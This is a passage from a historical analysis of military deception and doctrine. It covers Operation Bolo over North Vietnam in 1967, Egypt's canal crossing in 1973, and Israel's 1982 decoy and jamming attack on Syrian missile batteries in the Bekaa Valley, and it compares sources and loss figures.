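The force from Da Nang flew up the coast to a point off Haiphong, assessed the weather and stayed out. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *OPERATION BOLO* says that the force came in and blocked the MiGs' escape, but this looks like a description of the plan. Without that force, and with cloud covering the runways, the Americans couldn't stop the surviving MiGs from landing, so the plan to run them out of fuel failed even though the disguise had worked.

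Antuña criticizes Olds for paying too little attention to how long the North Vietnamese would take to react. Each flight had fuel for only about five minutes in the target area, and the schedule depended on MiGs appearing promptly. North Vietnamese controllers had ordered a short delay because of the weather, which would have defeated the plan if Olds had sent everyone home after his first pass over Phuc Yen.

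### Seven MiGs or five

Vietnamese accounts, which the aviation historian István Toperczer uses in his histories of the North Vietnamese air force, say that North Vietnam lost five MiG-21s that day and that all five pilots ejected safely. The usual American figure is seven MiG-21s. Halvorsen gives between seven and nine, depending on who counted, and two American pilots claimed probable victories beyond the confirmed ones.

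American rules did not require wreckage to credit a victory. Futrell and colleagues explain that an enemy aircraft counted as destroyed if, for example, it exploded, caught fire, lost a part it needed to fly or entered a position from which it couldn't recover. One witness in the air could be enough. On 2 January, cloud made some claims hard to check. Several American crews saw a MiG explode or a pilot eject, but at least two of the seven MiGs were last seen spinning into the cloud. One or both might have recovered beneath it, although a MiG just hit by a missile would have been unlikely to.

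The North Vietnamese could also have left losses out of their records. The two sides' counts for Bolo differ by about the same proportion as their counts for the whole war, in which American sources claim 195 air-to-air victories and the North Vietnamese acknowledge 134 losses. Bolo was a clear American success by either count.

Seven aircraft would have been 44 percent of a force of 16, which is why many accounts say that Bolo destroyed half of the MiG-21s. Five would have been 31 percent. Trevithick gives an American estimate of 20 to 25 MiG-21s before the battle, which would make the share even smaller. According to the official history, North Vietnam had more MiG-21s in crates at Phuc Yen. If the Vietnamese accounts are right that the pilots survived, North Vietnam lost only aircraft, some of which it could replace with the crated ones.

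### The second trick and the quiet months

North Vietnam's MiGs kept flying at first. On 3 and 4 January they attacked American weather reconnaissance aircraft and forced them to abandon their missions. These attacks gave the Americans another habit to exploit. On 5 January two armed F-4s flew a typical reconnaissance route, close enough together to look like a single aircraft on radar, but nothing happened. Another pair tried the next day, met four MiG-21s northwest of Hanoi and shot down two.

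The North Vietnamese fell for a second disguise within four days of the first. They may not have had time to spread the lesson, or they may have concluded only that F-105 formations were suspicious. The Americans had also changed the disguise, so a controller who had learned to distrust the jamming pods would still have believed he was tracking a lone reconnaissance aircraft.

Sources differ on how long the MiGs then stayed away. *March Doctrine Paragon* (2025), an article from the LeMay Center, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine center, claims that Bolo brought four months of freedom from North Vietnamese air attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the MiG-21s stood down for three months. The official history describes about two months in which the Americans sometimes saw MiGs but none attacked.

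The claim of four months is hard to reconcile with the official history's own record of the spring. On 10 March two MiG-21s made a pass at the leader of an F-105 flight near Thai Nguyen, and MiG-17s fired at him minutes later. By 19 April the North Vietnamese had clearly returned to the fight. Large groups of MiG-17s attacked several flights that day, including one of Wild Weasels, and shot down an aircraft helping to search for a lost crew. American pilots claimed to have shot down four MiG-17s.

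The ambushes don't fully explain the quiet period. The northeast monsoon lasted from late January through March, and according to the official history, weather limited the MiGs as much as the need for training did. Bolo and the second trick probably gave the Americans a few extra weeks of relief.

Operation Bolo may also have made North Vietnamese controllers less willing to trust their identification of a raid. In a hypothetical case, North Vietnam loses 5 percent of the MiGs it sends against real F-105s and 50 percent of those it sends into a trap. If one apparent F-105 raid in ten is a trap, the average loss rises from 5 to 9.5 percent. But the controllers would eventually learn if the traps stopped, and the Americans could keep using F-4s as bait only by taking them away from other work.

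### How the MiGs came back

According to Vietnamese accounts, the high command met on 8 January to work out what had gone wrong. It concluded that the MiG-21 pilots had come through the cloud too quickly and attacked before joining up. In future, small groups of MiG-21s would strike from above while MiG-17s attacked from the sides. Much of the MiG-21 force then withdrew from combat to train.

By April the MiG-17 pilots had also adopted a defensive circle, in which each pilot covered the tail of the one in front. Their planes could turn more tightly than the American jets, so an American who tried to get behind one MiG was likely to find another behind him. The official history notes that the circle let a few experienced pilots fight alongside many beginners. American crews learned to make one fast attack and leave, much as the MiG-21 pilots had been doing to them.

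The new tactics took months to work well. The North Vietnamese lost many aircraft in the spring and grounded their fighters several times between June and August for more training. On 23 August, as a large raid approached a rail yard near Hanoi, MiG-17s attacked the formation and drew its attention. Two MiG-21s had stayed low to hide from American radar. Their controllers directed them around the formation and up to about 8,500 meters, and they dived on it from behind. The MiGs shot down two F-4s and, by Vietnamese accounts, lost none of their own, although an American pilot claimed to have shot down a MiG-17.

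Attacking fast from above and behind was a better answer to Bolo than learning to recognize disguised F-4s. Such an attack could succeed against either F-4s or the F-105s they had imitated, so a controller's mistake was less likely to be disastrous. From August 1967 to February 1968, North Vietnamese fighters shot down 22 U.S. Air Force aircraft and lost 20 of their own.

Olds led the escort on 23 August. American intelligence had watched the MiGs practice the attack for ten days beforehand, but nobody had told his wing.

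## Egypt's use of Israeli doctrine in the October War, 1973

Egypt planned its campaign in the October War around Israel's habits. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula up to the Suez Canal from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked across the canal while Syria attacked the Golan Heights.

*The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Gawrych, 1996), a study for the US Army's staff college, attributes Israel's 1967 victory to intelligence, air power and tanks. Israel prepared to win the next war the same way, so Egypt could expect Israeli tanks to counterattack immediately, with little infantry, and aircraft to do much of the work that other armies gave to artillery. Egypt could also expect Israel to wait for a clear warning before calling up the reserves on which its army depended.

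Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to take a strip of the canal's east bank and inflict heavy losses, which he hoped would bring Israel and the United States to negotiate. He didn't expect to defeat Israel, and in 1971 he told his generals that holding even ten centimeters of Sinai would help him. This modest aim let the Egyptians fight close to the canal, where they had prepared for the Israeli response.

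### Tanks without infantry

Under Israel's defensive plan, Dovecoat, tanks would drive to the edge of the canal and fight between the small forts of the Bar-Lev Line. Two more armored brigades waited behind them to reinforce or counterattack. Tanks with little or no infantry had led the advance across Sinai in 1967, and Israel had since converted several infantry brigades to armor.

Egypt gave its infantry two weapons to stop Israeli tanks. The Sagger was a missile that a soldier steered to its target through a wire trailing behind it. Gawrych gives its range as about a mile. The RPG-7, an unguided rocket fired from the shoulder, reached about 300 meters. According to the CIA's declassified study *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Sagger crews opened fire at long range and continued until the tanks were too close for the missile, by which time the tanks were coming within reach of the RPG-7s.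 A tank moving at 20 km/h would need about four minutes to get from the Sagger's maximum range to the RPG-7's.

The first Egyptian infantry crossed in rubber boats, hours before any bridge was ready, and set up ambushes inland with Sagger anti-tank missiles. Other Sagger crews fired from tall earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, which had looked like observation posts.

The Sagger had a weakness much like that of the radar-guided missiles in Vietnam. Its operator had to steer it throughout its flight, which took 20 to 30 seconds at maximum range, so a tank crew that saw the launch could take cover or shoot at him. But few Israeli crews were looking for Sagger operators on the first day. Company commanders didn't expect infantry ambushes and had sent nobody ahead to check.

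About 460 Israeli reservists held sixteen strongpoints, and by late that evening the Egyptians had surrounded nearly all of them. Israeli doctrine forbade soldiers to abandon their comrades, alive or dead. The Egyptian command knew this and placed ambushes for the tanks that would come to rescue the garrisons. Gawrych attributes most of the heavy Israeli losses of the first two days largely to these rescue attempts. On the first night one tank force reached the strongpoint at Qantara, but headquarters ordered it to withdraw without the garrison, and it had to fight its way out.

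Israeli commanders also expected a large attack to have a main effort, a point where the enemy concentrated its forces. Egypt sent five infantry divisions across the Suez Canal on a broad front with no main effort, and the Israelis lost hours looking for one.

Israel had about 290 tanks in Sinai when the war began, and roughly half were out of action within 36 hours, although crews later repaired many. The brigade near Qantara had 11 of its 50 tanks left by early morning on 7 October. By then, 280 Egyptian soldiers had been killed. Egypt's studies had predicted 17,000 casualties for the crossing.

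### Aircraft in place of artillery

Israel spent more than half its defense budget on its air force. It had 48 artillery pieces in Sinai, while Egypt opened the war with about 2,000. Israeli pilots were supposed to destroy the Egyptian air defenses first and then act as "flying artillery" for the tanks.

The Egyptians knew that their pilots couldn't match the Israelis, so they relied on missiles and guns. Along the canal they had about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 missile units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. The weapons covered different altitudes. Their radars used so many frequencies that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all, and Israel had nothing that could jam the SA-6.

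Israeli pilots spent the first four days trying to cut the bridges over the canal. Egypt had anticipated this and placed heavy defenses within range of the bridges. Engineers could replace a bombed section of a bridge in about an hour. Lieutenant General David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, said that everyone was delighted when his pilots destroyed seven bridges, but the bridges were working again the next day.

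Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports that Israel lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties in the first three days, or roughly 4 percent. The CIA figures are lower:

| Front and period | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fronts, first three days | 50 | about 1,220 | 4.1% | Air & Space Forces Association |
| Egypt, 6 to 9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69% | CIA |
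| Egypt, rest of the war | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29% | CIA |
| Syria, 6 to 13 October | 43 | 1,541 (strikes only) | 2.79% | CIA |

The two sets of figures cover different fronts and days, but that can't fully explain the gap between them, since the CIA counts more sorties over Egypt alone than the other source counts over both fronts. The 4 percent figure probably leaves out fighter patrols. An aircraft has a 44 percent chance of surviving twenty sorties at a 4 percent loss rate, and a 71 percent chance at 1.69 percent.

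Israel's aircraft loss rate on its worst day over Egypt was 2.86 percent, lower than the 3.9 percent on the first day of the 1967 war. The CIA analysts called the Egyptian air defense's record of shooting down aircraft dismal, but they thought the defense had done its main job of protecting the army. Israeli pilots stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid the guns and gain time to dodge missiles, and their bombing was much less accurate from that height. They almost never strafed or dropped napalm on the crowded bridgeheads, because both required a long, low approach. Israeli tanks therefore had to fight without most of the air support they were supposed to get under Israeli doctrine.

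### Exercises that hid the build-up

Israel planned on about 48 hours' warning, which the director of Military Intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Ze'ira, had confidently promised. Egypt could hardly hide five divisions from soldiers watching across some 200 meters of water, so it got the Israelis used to seeing them.

Egyptian troops rehearsed the crossing for years, often in full view of the Bar-Lev Line. In December 1971 Israeli observers watched Egyptian engineers cut through a mock sand wall with water hoses, but failed to conclude that Egypt would do the same to the 50-foot sand wall Israel had built along the canal. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need six to eight hours to get through it. With hoses, the Egyptians took two or three hours, except in the south, where the wall contained more clay.

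Egypt carried out its final build-up during annual autumn maneuvers that it had announced well in advance. Units moved up to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind the Egyptian rampart. On 4 October, Egypt announced that it was sending 20,000 troops home. Egyptian platoon commanders learned of the war only six hours before it began.

An earlier alarm had made Israeli officers less willing to question Military Intelligence. In May 1973, Arab military activity worried Israel enough that it called up some reserves at great expense, although Military Intelligence said war was very unlikely, and no war came. The CIA study suggests that Egypt may have been close to attacking that spring and held off in the hope of diplomatic progress. The delay made the next warning less believable, though this may have been luck rather than the result of a deliberate false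 alarm.

American analysts also misread the exercises. On 4 October the CIA's Middle East expert, Samuel Hoskinson, doubted that Egypt would attack and thought it was holding maneuvers, as it had in the previous two years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. In its postmortem that December, the agency called its assessments "starkly" wrong, New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported.

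The exercises worked partly because Israeli intelligence officers already thought Egypt would not start a major war until it had an air force that could challenge Israel's, which was still a couple of years away. This belief made it easier for them to accept an innocent explanation for each new sign of war.

At about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, Israel's leaders heard from a trusted source that the attack would come at 18:00, but it began at 14:05. Major General Shmuel Gonen, the Israeli commander in the south, had orders to avoid provocation and planned to move his tanks forward late in the afternoon, so most were still well back from the canal when the shelling started.

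Egypt also tried to disrupt the mobilization that followed. Israeli reservists had to cross Sinai on a few roads, and Egypt landed commandos by helicopter to ambush them. On 7 October one company held up a reserve armored brigade near Romani, destroying a dozen tanks and losing 75 men. By one Israeli estimate, Egypt sent about 1,700 commandos in all and lost 1,100 of them killed, wounded or captured. Egypt might have done more damage by bombing the traffic jams on the road from al-Arish to Qantara. An Israeli general caught in one doubted that his convoys would have survived an air attack.

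### The counterattack of 8 October

By midday on 8 October, most of two Israeli reserve armored divisions had reached the front. Major General Avraham Adan's 162nd Division was near Qantara, without most of its artillery. Ariel Sharon's 143rd was farther south, opposite Ismailia.

Adan's division attacked early that day, apparently to capture one or more Egyptian bridges near Firdan. Two of its armored brigades made good progress through the morning, and part of one may have reached the canal. In the late afternoon the Egyptians fired the heaviest barrage of anti-tank missiles of the war. By sunset they had driven the Israelis back, with heavy losses in men and tanks.

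During the attack, a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Yagouri, which the CIA calls the 190th, ran into a large Egyptian ambush near Qantara that destroyed or damaged nearly all its tanks. Under the Dovecoat plan, a forward battalion had 36 tanks, so Yagouri may have lost about that many if his unit was at full strength. The Egyptians captured him and showed him on television, where Israelis could see him. By the next day Israel had sent about 700 tanks into Sinai, but only 300 were working. Some of the others may have needed only maintenance.

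CIA analysts considered missiles the primary cause of Israeli tank losses in the first two or three days, but concluded that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the whole war. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had certainly destroyed 8. Another 11 had several hits, any of which might have been fatal, and Saggers had possibly destroyed 18 more. At most, Saggers destroyed 37 tanks, or 31 percent of the sample.

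But the sample probably greatly understates how much of the damage on 8 October was done by missiles. It leaves out tanks that Egypt captured, many of which Saggers had probably hit, and tanks that Israeli crews repaired. Syria also used far fewer anti-tank missiles than Egypt, which lowers their share for the war as a whole.

Israeli orders made the Egyptians' task easier. Adan attacked with two brigades, although most of two divisions were in the area. He had little artillery to keep the missile crews under fire and too few infantry to find them. His apparent objective was the bridges, which the Egyptians had most reason to protect. Poor reconnaissance could explain the first ambushes, but by 8 October Israeli commanders had been losing tanks to missile crews for nearly two days.

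The same weapon did much less harm once the Israelis changed their tactics. One tank in each formation watched for launches and warned the others. Crews fired at the launch point, which often made the operator lose control of the missile. They also tried shooting at places where a missile crew might be hiding, but this wasted ammunition. What worked best was sending infantry with the tanks to deal with the missile crews. In 1967 unsupported Israeli tanks had beaten Egyptian infantry who had no such weapons, so the defeats of 1973 seem to have required both the missiles and the old tactics. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the Egyptians were better at defending prepared positions than at the mobile fighting that came later.)

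### Surprise or doctrine

The intelligence failure could also explain the early losses. With two days' warning, Israel would have had reserves near the canal, and its pilots could have attacked the missile belt before they had to support ground troops. David Ivry, then second in command of the air force, said later that the surprise had left no time for this. The Golan front also suggests that warning mattered. Elazar, worried about Syria, reinforced the Golan Heights with an armored brigade shortly before the war, and Gawrych believes these tanks saved the Heights from certain capture.

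In Sinai, however, a warning would have put more tanks at the water's edge, where they would still have lacked enough infantry and been within range of the Saggers on the Egyptian mounds. Some even argued that Gonen's delay was fortunate because it kept his tanks out of the opening barrage. The CIA analysts disagreed, since artillery rarely destroyed tanks. An Israeli commission of inquiry censured Gonen for the delay.

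By the end of 1971, Israeli intelligence knew how Egypt intended to cross the Suez Canal. Israel was wrong about whether and when Egypt would attack, but it had nearly two years to prepare for the method and did little to change its tank tactics.

The Israeli counterattack of 8 October is the best evidence that doctrine mattered. Surprise still affected it, because Adan's artillery had not arrived and Egypt's missile belt was intact. But the Israelis knew by then that Egypt had crossed in strength, and Adan's tanks still attacked much as Egypt had expected. Surprise probably explains most of the ease of the crossing, but doctrine better explains the tank losses that followed.

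### The Egyptian advance of 14 October

Egypt planned to pause for several days after the crossing while Israel wore itself out attacking the bridgeheads. After 8 October the Israelis stopped attacking them. The Egyptians made several small attacks a day, and these soon became predictable too. Tanks advanced slowly, followed by infantry in armored carriers. The infantry got out about two kilometers from the Israelis and walked. The Israelis usually beat these attacks off easily.

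The Israelis hoped the Egyptians would advance deeper, which would take them away from their air defenses and thin out their anti-tank defenses. The Egyptians knew this and had meant to stay where they were. Their anti-aircraft missiles covered only about twenty kilometers into Sinai, while the mountain passes that many generals wanted to capture were at least fifty kilometers from the canal. SA-2 and SA-3 units needed nine hours or more to move. The chief of staff, Saad al-Din Shazli, had opposed any drive on the passes as suicidal.

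On 14 October Egypt advanced anyway, reportedly toward the passes. It may have wanted to draw Israeli forces away from Syria. If so, it was too late, because Israel had already pushed the Syrians back and begun moving troops to Sinai. Egypt reportedly lost 200 tanks in the one-day attack. It also lost 28 aircraft that day, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. An Egyptian division commander later said the Israeli air force inflicted "unacceptable losses" when his side moved beyond its missile cover.

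Aircraft probably did not destroy most of the 200 tanks. The CIA estimated that Israeli tanks had hit 90 percent of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war. When the Egyptians left the bridgeheads, they also moved away from the infantry positions that had protected them against Israeli tanks, and this may have hurt them more than losing their missile cover.

The CIA analysts traced many of Egypt's later difficulties to its training, which had prepared the army to carry out a fixed sequence of actions with little direction from above. This worked very well for the crossing, but Egyptian commanders struggled when they had to respond to events they hadn't rehearsed. On the night of 15 October, Sharon's troops began crossing the canal to the west bank. Egypt had moved most of its combat forces to the east bank, and its field commanders played down the size of the Israeli force. On 18 October, as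 a second Israeli division began to cross, Egyptian radio was still reporting that seven tanks had crossed and been forced back.

Israeli ground forces destroyed many of the missile sites west of the canal, which let Israeli aircraft support the troops much more effectively. The Israelis had surrounded Egypt's Third Army by the ceasefire on 24 October. But even late in the war Israel lost five F-4s in a single raid, and its air force had no reliable way to defeat a missile belt until it used decoys against Syrian batteries in 1982.

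## Israeli decoys and Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel's air force spent the nine years after the 1973 war developing methods for attacking missile belts like Egypt's. It used these methods against Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on the afternoon of 9 June 1982 and, by most accounts, destroyed nearly all the batteries without losing an aircraft.

Syrian troops had been in Lebanon since 1976. In April 1981 Israeli aircraft shot down two Syrian helicopters there, and Syria moved missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley. The missiles restricted Israeli reconnaissance flights and threatened any aircraft that supported a ground operation. On 6 June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon to attack the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had been shelling northern Israel. By the next day, Israeli troops were also clashing with the Syrians.

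### Two Syrian habits

*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a student paper from the US Air Force's staff college, identifies two Syrian mistakes that shaped the Israeli plan. The Syrians left their SA-6 missile batteries dug in for more than a year, even though the SA-6 is mobile. They also switched on their radars often and used more of them than they needed in practice engagements.

Israel used small drones to exploit both habits. The Mastiff carried a stabilized television camera and a panoramic camera to locate the batteries. Its pictures could stay accurate for months, whereas in Vietnam even a day-old photograph had been a poor guide to a missile site's position. The Scout carried receivers that recorded radar signals, and analysts used the recordings to work out the exact frequencies of the Syrian radars, which Israel needed for its jammers and anti-radiation missiles. Each practice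 engagement gave the Israelis more signals to record, and the unnecessary use of radars may have revealed some that Israel would otherwise have first encountered in battle.

The Syrians grew used to the drones. Clary thinks that by June 1982 the slow Mastiffs and Scouts probably attracted little attention.

### Eight exercises and an invasion

Israel also accustomed its opponents to troop movements, much as Egypt had done before the 1973 war. It held eight exercises near the Lebanese border in the 13 months before the invasion, and the invasion itself looked like a ninth. *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (Clarke, 1983), a study by ten officers at the US National War College, reports that Syria stopped responding seriously after the fifth exercise.

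The exercises probably contributed more to the surprise of 6 June than to the success against the missiles, because by 9 June the war was three days old and Syrian missile crews could not have mistaken it for a drill. Another Syrian assumption mattered more that day. According to Clary, the Syrians remembered how many Israeli aircraft the SA-6 had hit in 1973 and concluded that Israel would consider an attack on the batteries too risky.

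Israeli pilots practiced against dummy SA-6 sites in the Negev desert, and the staff who would direct the attack rehearsed it many times in simulations.

### A day's delay

David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, describes the timing of the attack in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*. Israel's Northern Command wanted him to attack the batteries on Tuesday 8 June. Ivry recommended waiting another 24 hours because he had learned that Syria was about to rearrange its air defenses, and he wanted to see the new arrangement first.

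Overnight, Syria strengthened its defenses in the valley by moving SA-6 units from the Golan Heights into Lebanon. Israeli drones spotted five of them on the way, which raised the number of planned targets from 14 to 19, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. The move weakened the defenses on the route to Damascus, so Ivry concluded that Syria wanted to keep the fighting inside Lebanon. That conclusion helped persuade Israeli leaders that they could attack the missiles without starting a full-scale war.

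The move also means that Clary's point about the dug-in batteries does not apply to all 19. Five had been in the valley for only about a day, so old photographs could not have shown them. The Israelis found them because they kept at least two drones in the air and were still tracking the batteries on the morning of the attack.

Ivry planned to attack at noon on Wednesday, but the cabinet was still talking, so he postponed the start to 14:00. Ivry recalls that approval came after 11:00, which left more than two hours for final preparations. (Clarke puts the start at 15:00.)

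### The attack on the batteries

Clary describes all 19 sites as SA-6 sites, but Ivry and Clarke describe a mixture. Clarke estimates that the Syrians had 40 to 60 SA-6 launchers with 180 missiles ready to fire, plus 12 older SA-2 missiles and about 21 SA-3s. They also had 450 to 500 anti-aircraft guns.

As the Israeli force set out, Syria ordered its patrolling fighters to land. Ivry told the Air & Space Forces Association that Syrian commanders wanted "a free-fire zone to shoot anybody who flies," and that they trusted their missiles too much to risk their aircraft. The order made some sense, since the Israelis had already shot down quite a few Syrian fighters and grounding the rest kept the batteries from hitting them by mistake. But it also gave the missile crews less reason to check their targets, because with no friendly aircraft in the air, they could assume that any fast-moving echo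 was Israeli.

Many of the first fast-moving echoes were decoys. Mastiff and Scout drones had gone in ahead to confirm the radars' positions and frequencies. Israel then sent a large force of Samson gliders and Delilahs, which Clary describes as launched from the ground. On a radar screen, both the Samsons and the Delilahs looked much more like attacking aircraft than the slow drones did.

The decoys approached from the south and west, with the afternoon sun behind them. This made it harder for crews to follow them with optical sights, so the crews had to use their radars, which were easier to deceive and exposed them to anti-radiation missiles. (The June sun is still high at that hour, so it may not have helped much.)

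According to Clary, the Syrians fired most of their available missiles at the decoys. This could quickly disarm a battery. If a battery had four launchers with three missiles each and fired two missiles at every target, it would run out after six targets and have to reload. At that rate, 90 decoys would be enough to empty 15 batteries.

The Israelis monitored the Syrian radars from a Boeing 707 full of receivers. Once they had confirmed that the radars were fully active and the batteries were reloading for the first time, they began the main attack. The 707 jammed the radars, as did jammers on the ground, on helicopters and on the attacking aircraft. Rockets scattered chaff. Artillery shelled the sites, and observers corrected its aim using television pictures from the Mastiff drones. A squadron of F-4s flew in low behind the mountains and fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars.

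The Israelis had good reason to jam the radars only after the decoys had fooled the Syrian crews. As Ivry explained, an air force can't jam a signal it also wants to listen to. Jamming from the start would also have hidden the decoys from the crews.

The commander of the attack then used the drone pictures and the 707's receivers to find out which batteries still worked. Controllers aboard an E-2C radar plane guided the next aircraft through gaps in the defenses. Clarke estimates that 60 to 80 aircraft took part in these later waves. They flew in low from several directions at once and bombed the remaining launchers and radar vehicles.

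The Syrians kept firing missiles from sites that no longer had radar, but the missiles had little chance of hitting a maneuvering aircraft. Crews also lit smoke screens against laser-guided bombs, but too late to hide anything, and the smoke showed Israeli pilots exactly where the sites were. The smoke may have been largely pointless anyway. Ivry said his pilots didn't use laser-guided bombs against working batteries because the bombs were too slow, though they could use them to finish off a site afterward.

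Finally, the Syrians turned off their surviving radars, which Clary calls "the ultimate act of futility." In the Bekaa, as later in Iraq, this did little to protect sites whose positions the attackers already knew. It worked much better for Serbian crews in 1999, who also moved their SA-6s.

### Fighters without controllers

About 20 minutes after the attack began, Syria sent up its fighters, mostly MiG-21s and MiG-23s. Ivry had left the attack on the missile batteries to a separate command team so that he could concentrate on the fighters. Drones over Syrian airfields showed the MiGs taking off, and the E-2C tracked them as they approached.

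Syrian pilots flew under ground-controlled intercept, taking directions by radio from controllers on the ground, and Israel jammed the frequencies. Clary quotes a witness on the ground who watched a group of Syrian fighters flying in figure eights, with the pilots having no idea what to do next. According to Clarke, some pilots leveled off and headed straight for Syria, and Israeli fighters shot them down on the way.

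The Syrian MiGs' radar-warning receivers covered only the nose and tail, so Israeli controllers sent fighters in from the side. Some Syrian pilots approached at one height and then climbed steeply toward an Israeli patrol, often into the sights of a second Israeli aircraft covering it.

Ivry let only four Israeli fighters into the battle at a time, for a minute or two, because he worried more about his pilots shooting each other down than about some MiGs escaping. He still counted about 26 MiGs shot down in the first half hour.

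Operation Bolo worked only because North Vietnamese controllers sent up their MiGs. In 1982 the Israelis could stop Syrian pilots from hearing their controllers, so they didn't need to predict what the controllers would decide.

### Counting the losses

The published totals for both batteries and aircraft differ:

| Source | Missile batteries | Syrian aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 16 to 19 disabled | 85 |
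| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed | 23 in the first engagement, 85 in all |
| Air & Space Forces Association | All 19 destroyed | 82 by the ceasefire in the text, 87 in a heading |

Another common count, 29 of 30 batteries, may include batteries that Israel attacked on later days or just across the Syrian border. The total of 19 is also uncertain, since Ivry's chapter says that the overnight move brought the number to more than 19. Ivry also remembers Aviem Sela, who helped lead the team directing the attack, coming upstairs during the battle to report on 13 batteries. If this was a running count, the published counts may differ partly because people stopped counting at different times. Accounts of the attack's length also vary, from Clary's ten minutes, which may cover only the opening strike, to the two hours in Ivry's interview.

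The aircraft totals are closer together, and they too may cover different dates. The 82 aircraft were shot down by noon on Friday 11 June, while Clary's total of 85 covers the whole operation. None of these figures comes from Syria.

Much of the evidence is still secret. Clary used only open sources and noted that Israel hadn't declassified its operations. His paper also draws on Clarke's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Clarke's team interviewed Israeli and American officials, but could publish only what the US Defense Intelligence Agency had cleared. In 1984, American intelligence agencies wrote their own study of the war. The CIA released it in 2021 but withheld most of the section on air operations.

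### How much the decoys mattered

Full launchers and working radars had made attacks on missile batteries very dangerous in 1973. If the decoys emptied many of the launchers and led Syrian crews to switch on their radars at the right moment, they removed much of this danger just before the first pilots arrived. This plausibly explains why Israel lost so few aircraft, but the explanation needs some qualification.

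The Syrians may have fired fewer missiles at the decoys than Clary suggests. One later count puts the number at 57 SA-6s, less than a third of the 180 that Clarke lists as ready to fire. If both numbers are right, many launchers were still loaded when the F-4s attacked, and jamming or confusion must have kept the crews from using them effectively.

Clary's description of the decoys relies on RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*, which mainly examines how the Soviets saw the battle. Clarke also describes a large decoy force, so there is little doubt that Israel used one. But in his interview, Ivry says that remotely piloted vehicles provoked the radars, and he doesn't mention the Samson or Delilah decoys. He may have been using "remotely piloted vehicles" loosely to include decoys. He may also have been reluctant to discuss them, since he writes that Israel did its best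 to conceal its methods.

Better aircraft explain little of Israel's success against the missile batteries. F-4s had the main role in that attack, with A-4s joining the later waves, and Syrian and Egyptian defenses had hit dozens of both types in 1973. In the air battle, Israel's new F-15s and F-16s clearly helped, but some of their most advanced weapons may have mattered less. Clary emphasizes heat-seeking missiles that Israeli pilots could fire from any direction, even head-on. Clarke reports that Israeli analysts found pilots had often fired from behind anyway in the first engagements, so they gave the senior pilots older, cheaper missiles.

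According to Weapons and Warfare, Shmuel Gordon wrote about 35 years later that Israel's "most important advantage" against the missiles was guided weapons that pilots could launch from a distance. These weapons would have been useful with or without decoys, but only against sites whose positions the Israelis knew.

The case for real-time intelligence is stronger. Without it, Israel would have planned for 14 batteries and met 19. Two weeks later, Syria moved more missiles into Lebanon and shot down an F-4. Ivry ordered an immediate strike and believed that it hit three of the four batteries. He credited constant tracking by drones and did not mention decoys. The episode shows that Israel could destroy batteries by tracking them closely, but it doesn't prove that decoys were unnecessary on 9 June, because four batteries are far easier to deal with than 19.

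Jamming was probably the most important factor in the air battle, in which the decoys had no direct part. The effect of rehearsal is harder to isolate, because rehearsal helped artillery, drones, jammers and several types of aircraft act in the right order. Ivry resisted naming one decisive weapon. He writes that an air force document of January 1974 called for a whole system against missiles, including intelligence, communications and training, and that Israel spent the following years building it.

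Israel knew where the batteries were and could hit them with artillery and bombs, so it could probably have destroyed most of them without the decoys. But it would probably have lost aircraft, perhaps many. The decoys therefore seem to have reduced Israel's losses more than they increased Syria's. Ivry told the Air & Space Forces Association that the absence of Israeli losses was also "mainly luck," given how many aircraft were flying in such a small area.

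### What Syria changed

Israeli officers worried that Syria would learn from the attack. At a briefing that evening, a former air force commander criticized Ivry for revealing Israel's methods in a limited war, because Syria could prepare for them before a larger one. Ivry took the criticism seriously but thought the deterrent effect was worth it. He later pointed out that Israel had not had to fight another major war by 2010, though there were many other reasons for this, including its peace with Egypt.

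Some Syrian crews adapted quickly. The batteries that Ivry's force hunted two weeks later kept moving and hid in villages. The Israelis had to follow them with drones and wait until they came out into less populated areas. Moving didn't save most of these batteries, but it made them much harder to destroy than the dug-in sites had been.

Syria's defenses showed further signs of change on 4 December 1983, when the Syrians shot down two of 28 American bombers attacking their positions in Lebanon. The New York Times' *U.S. Analysts Upgrade Opinion of Syrian Units* (1983) reported that American and NATO intelligence specialists found Syria's defenses far stronger and "more mobile than anticipated." Analysts also said the Syrians had apparently learned from their defeat by Israel to keep their radars off until they were under attack.

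This is only limited evidence that the SA-6 crews had changed. The Syrians fired about 40 missiles at the Americans, all of them SA-7s or SA-9s. One soldier can carry an SA-7, and the SA-9 travels on a light armored vehicle, so both were mobile to begin with. The SA-7 also homes on heat and needs no radar. (The newspaper calls the SA-9 radar-guided, but it is usually classed as a heat-seeker too.)

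The following May, the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), prepared with the Pentagon's intelligence services, gave a less favorable assessment. It concluded that the Syrians blamed the defeat on their Soviet weapons rather than on how they had used them. The Soviet Union had replaced all the lost aircraft and supplied new radars, an automated command system called Vektor 2 and long-range SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews. But the analysts saw few signs of new tactics, and Syrian fighter pilots were still training in the rigid Soviet style that had failed in 1982.

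Syrian complaints about some of the equipment were justified. Warning receivers, for example, didn't alert pilots to attacks from the side. But the SA-6 had worked well for Egypt and Syria in 1973, and although it was mobile, the Syrians left it in one place for a year.

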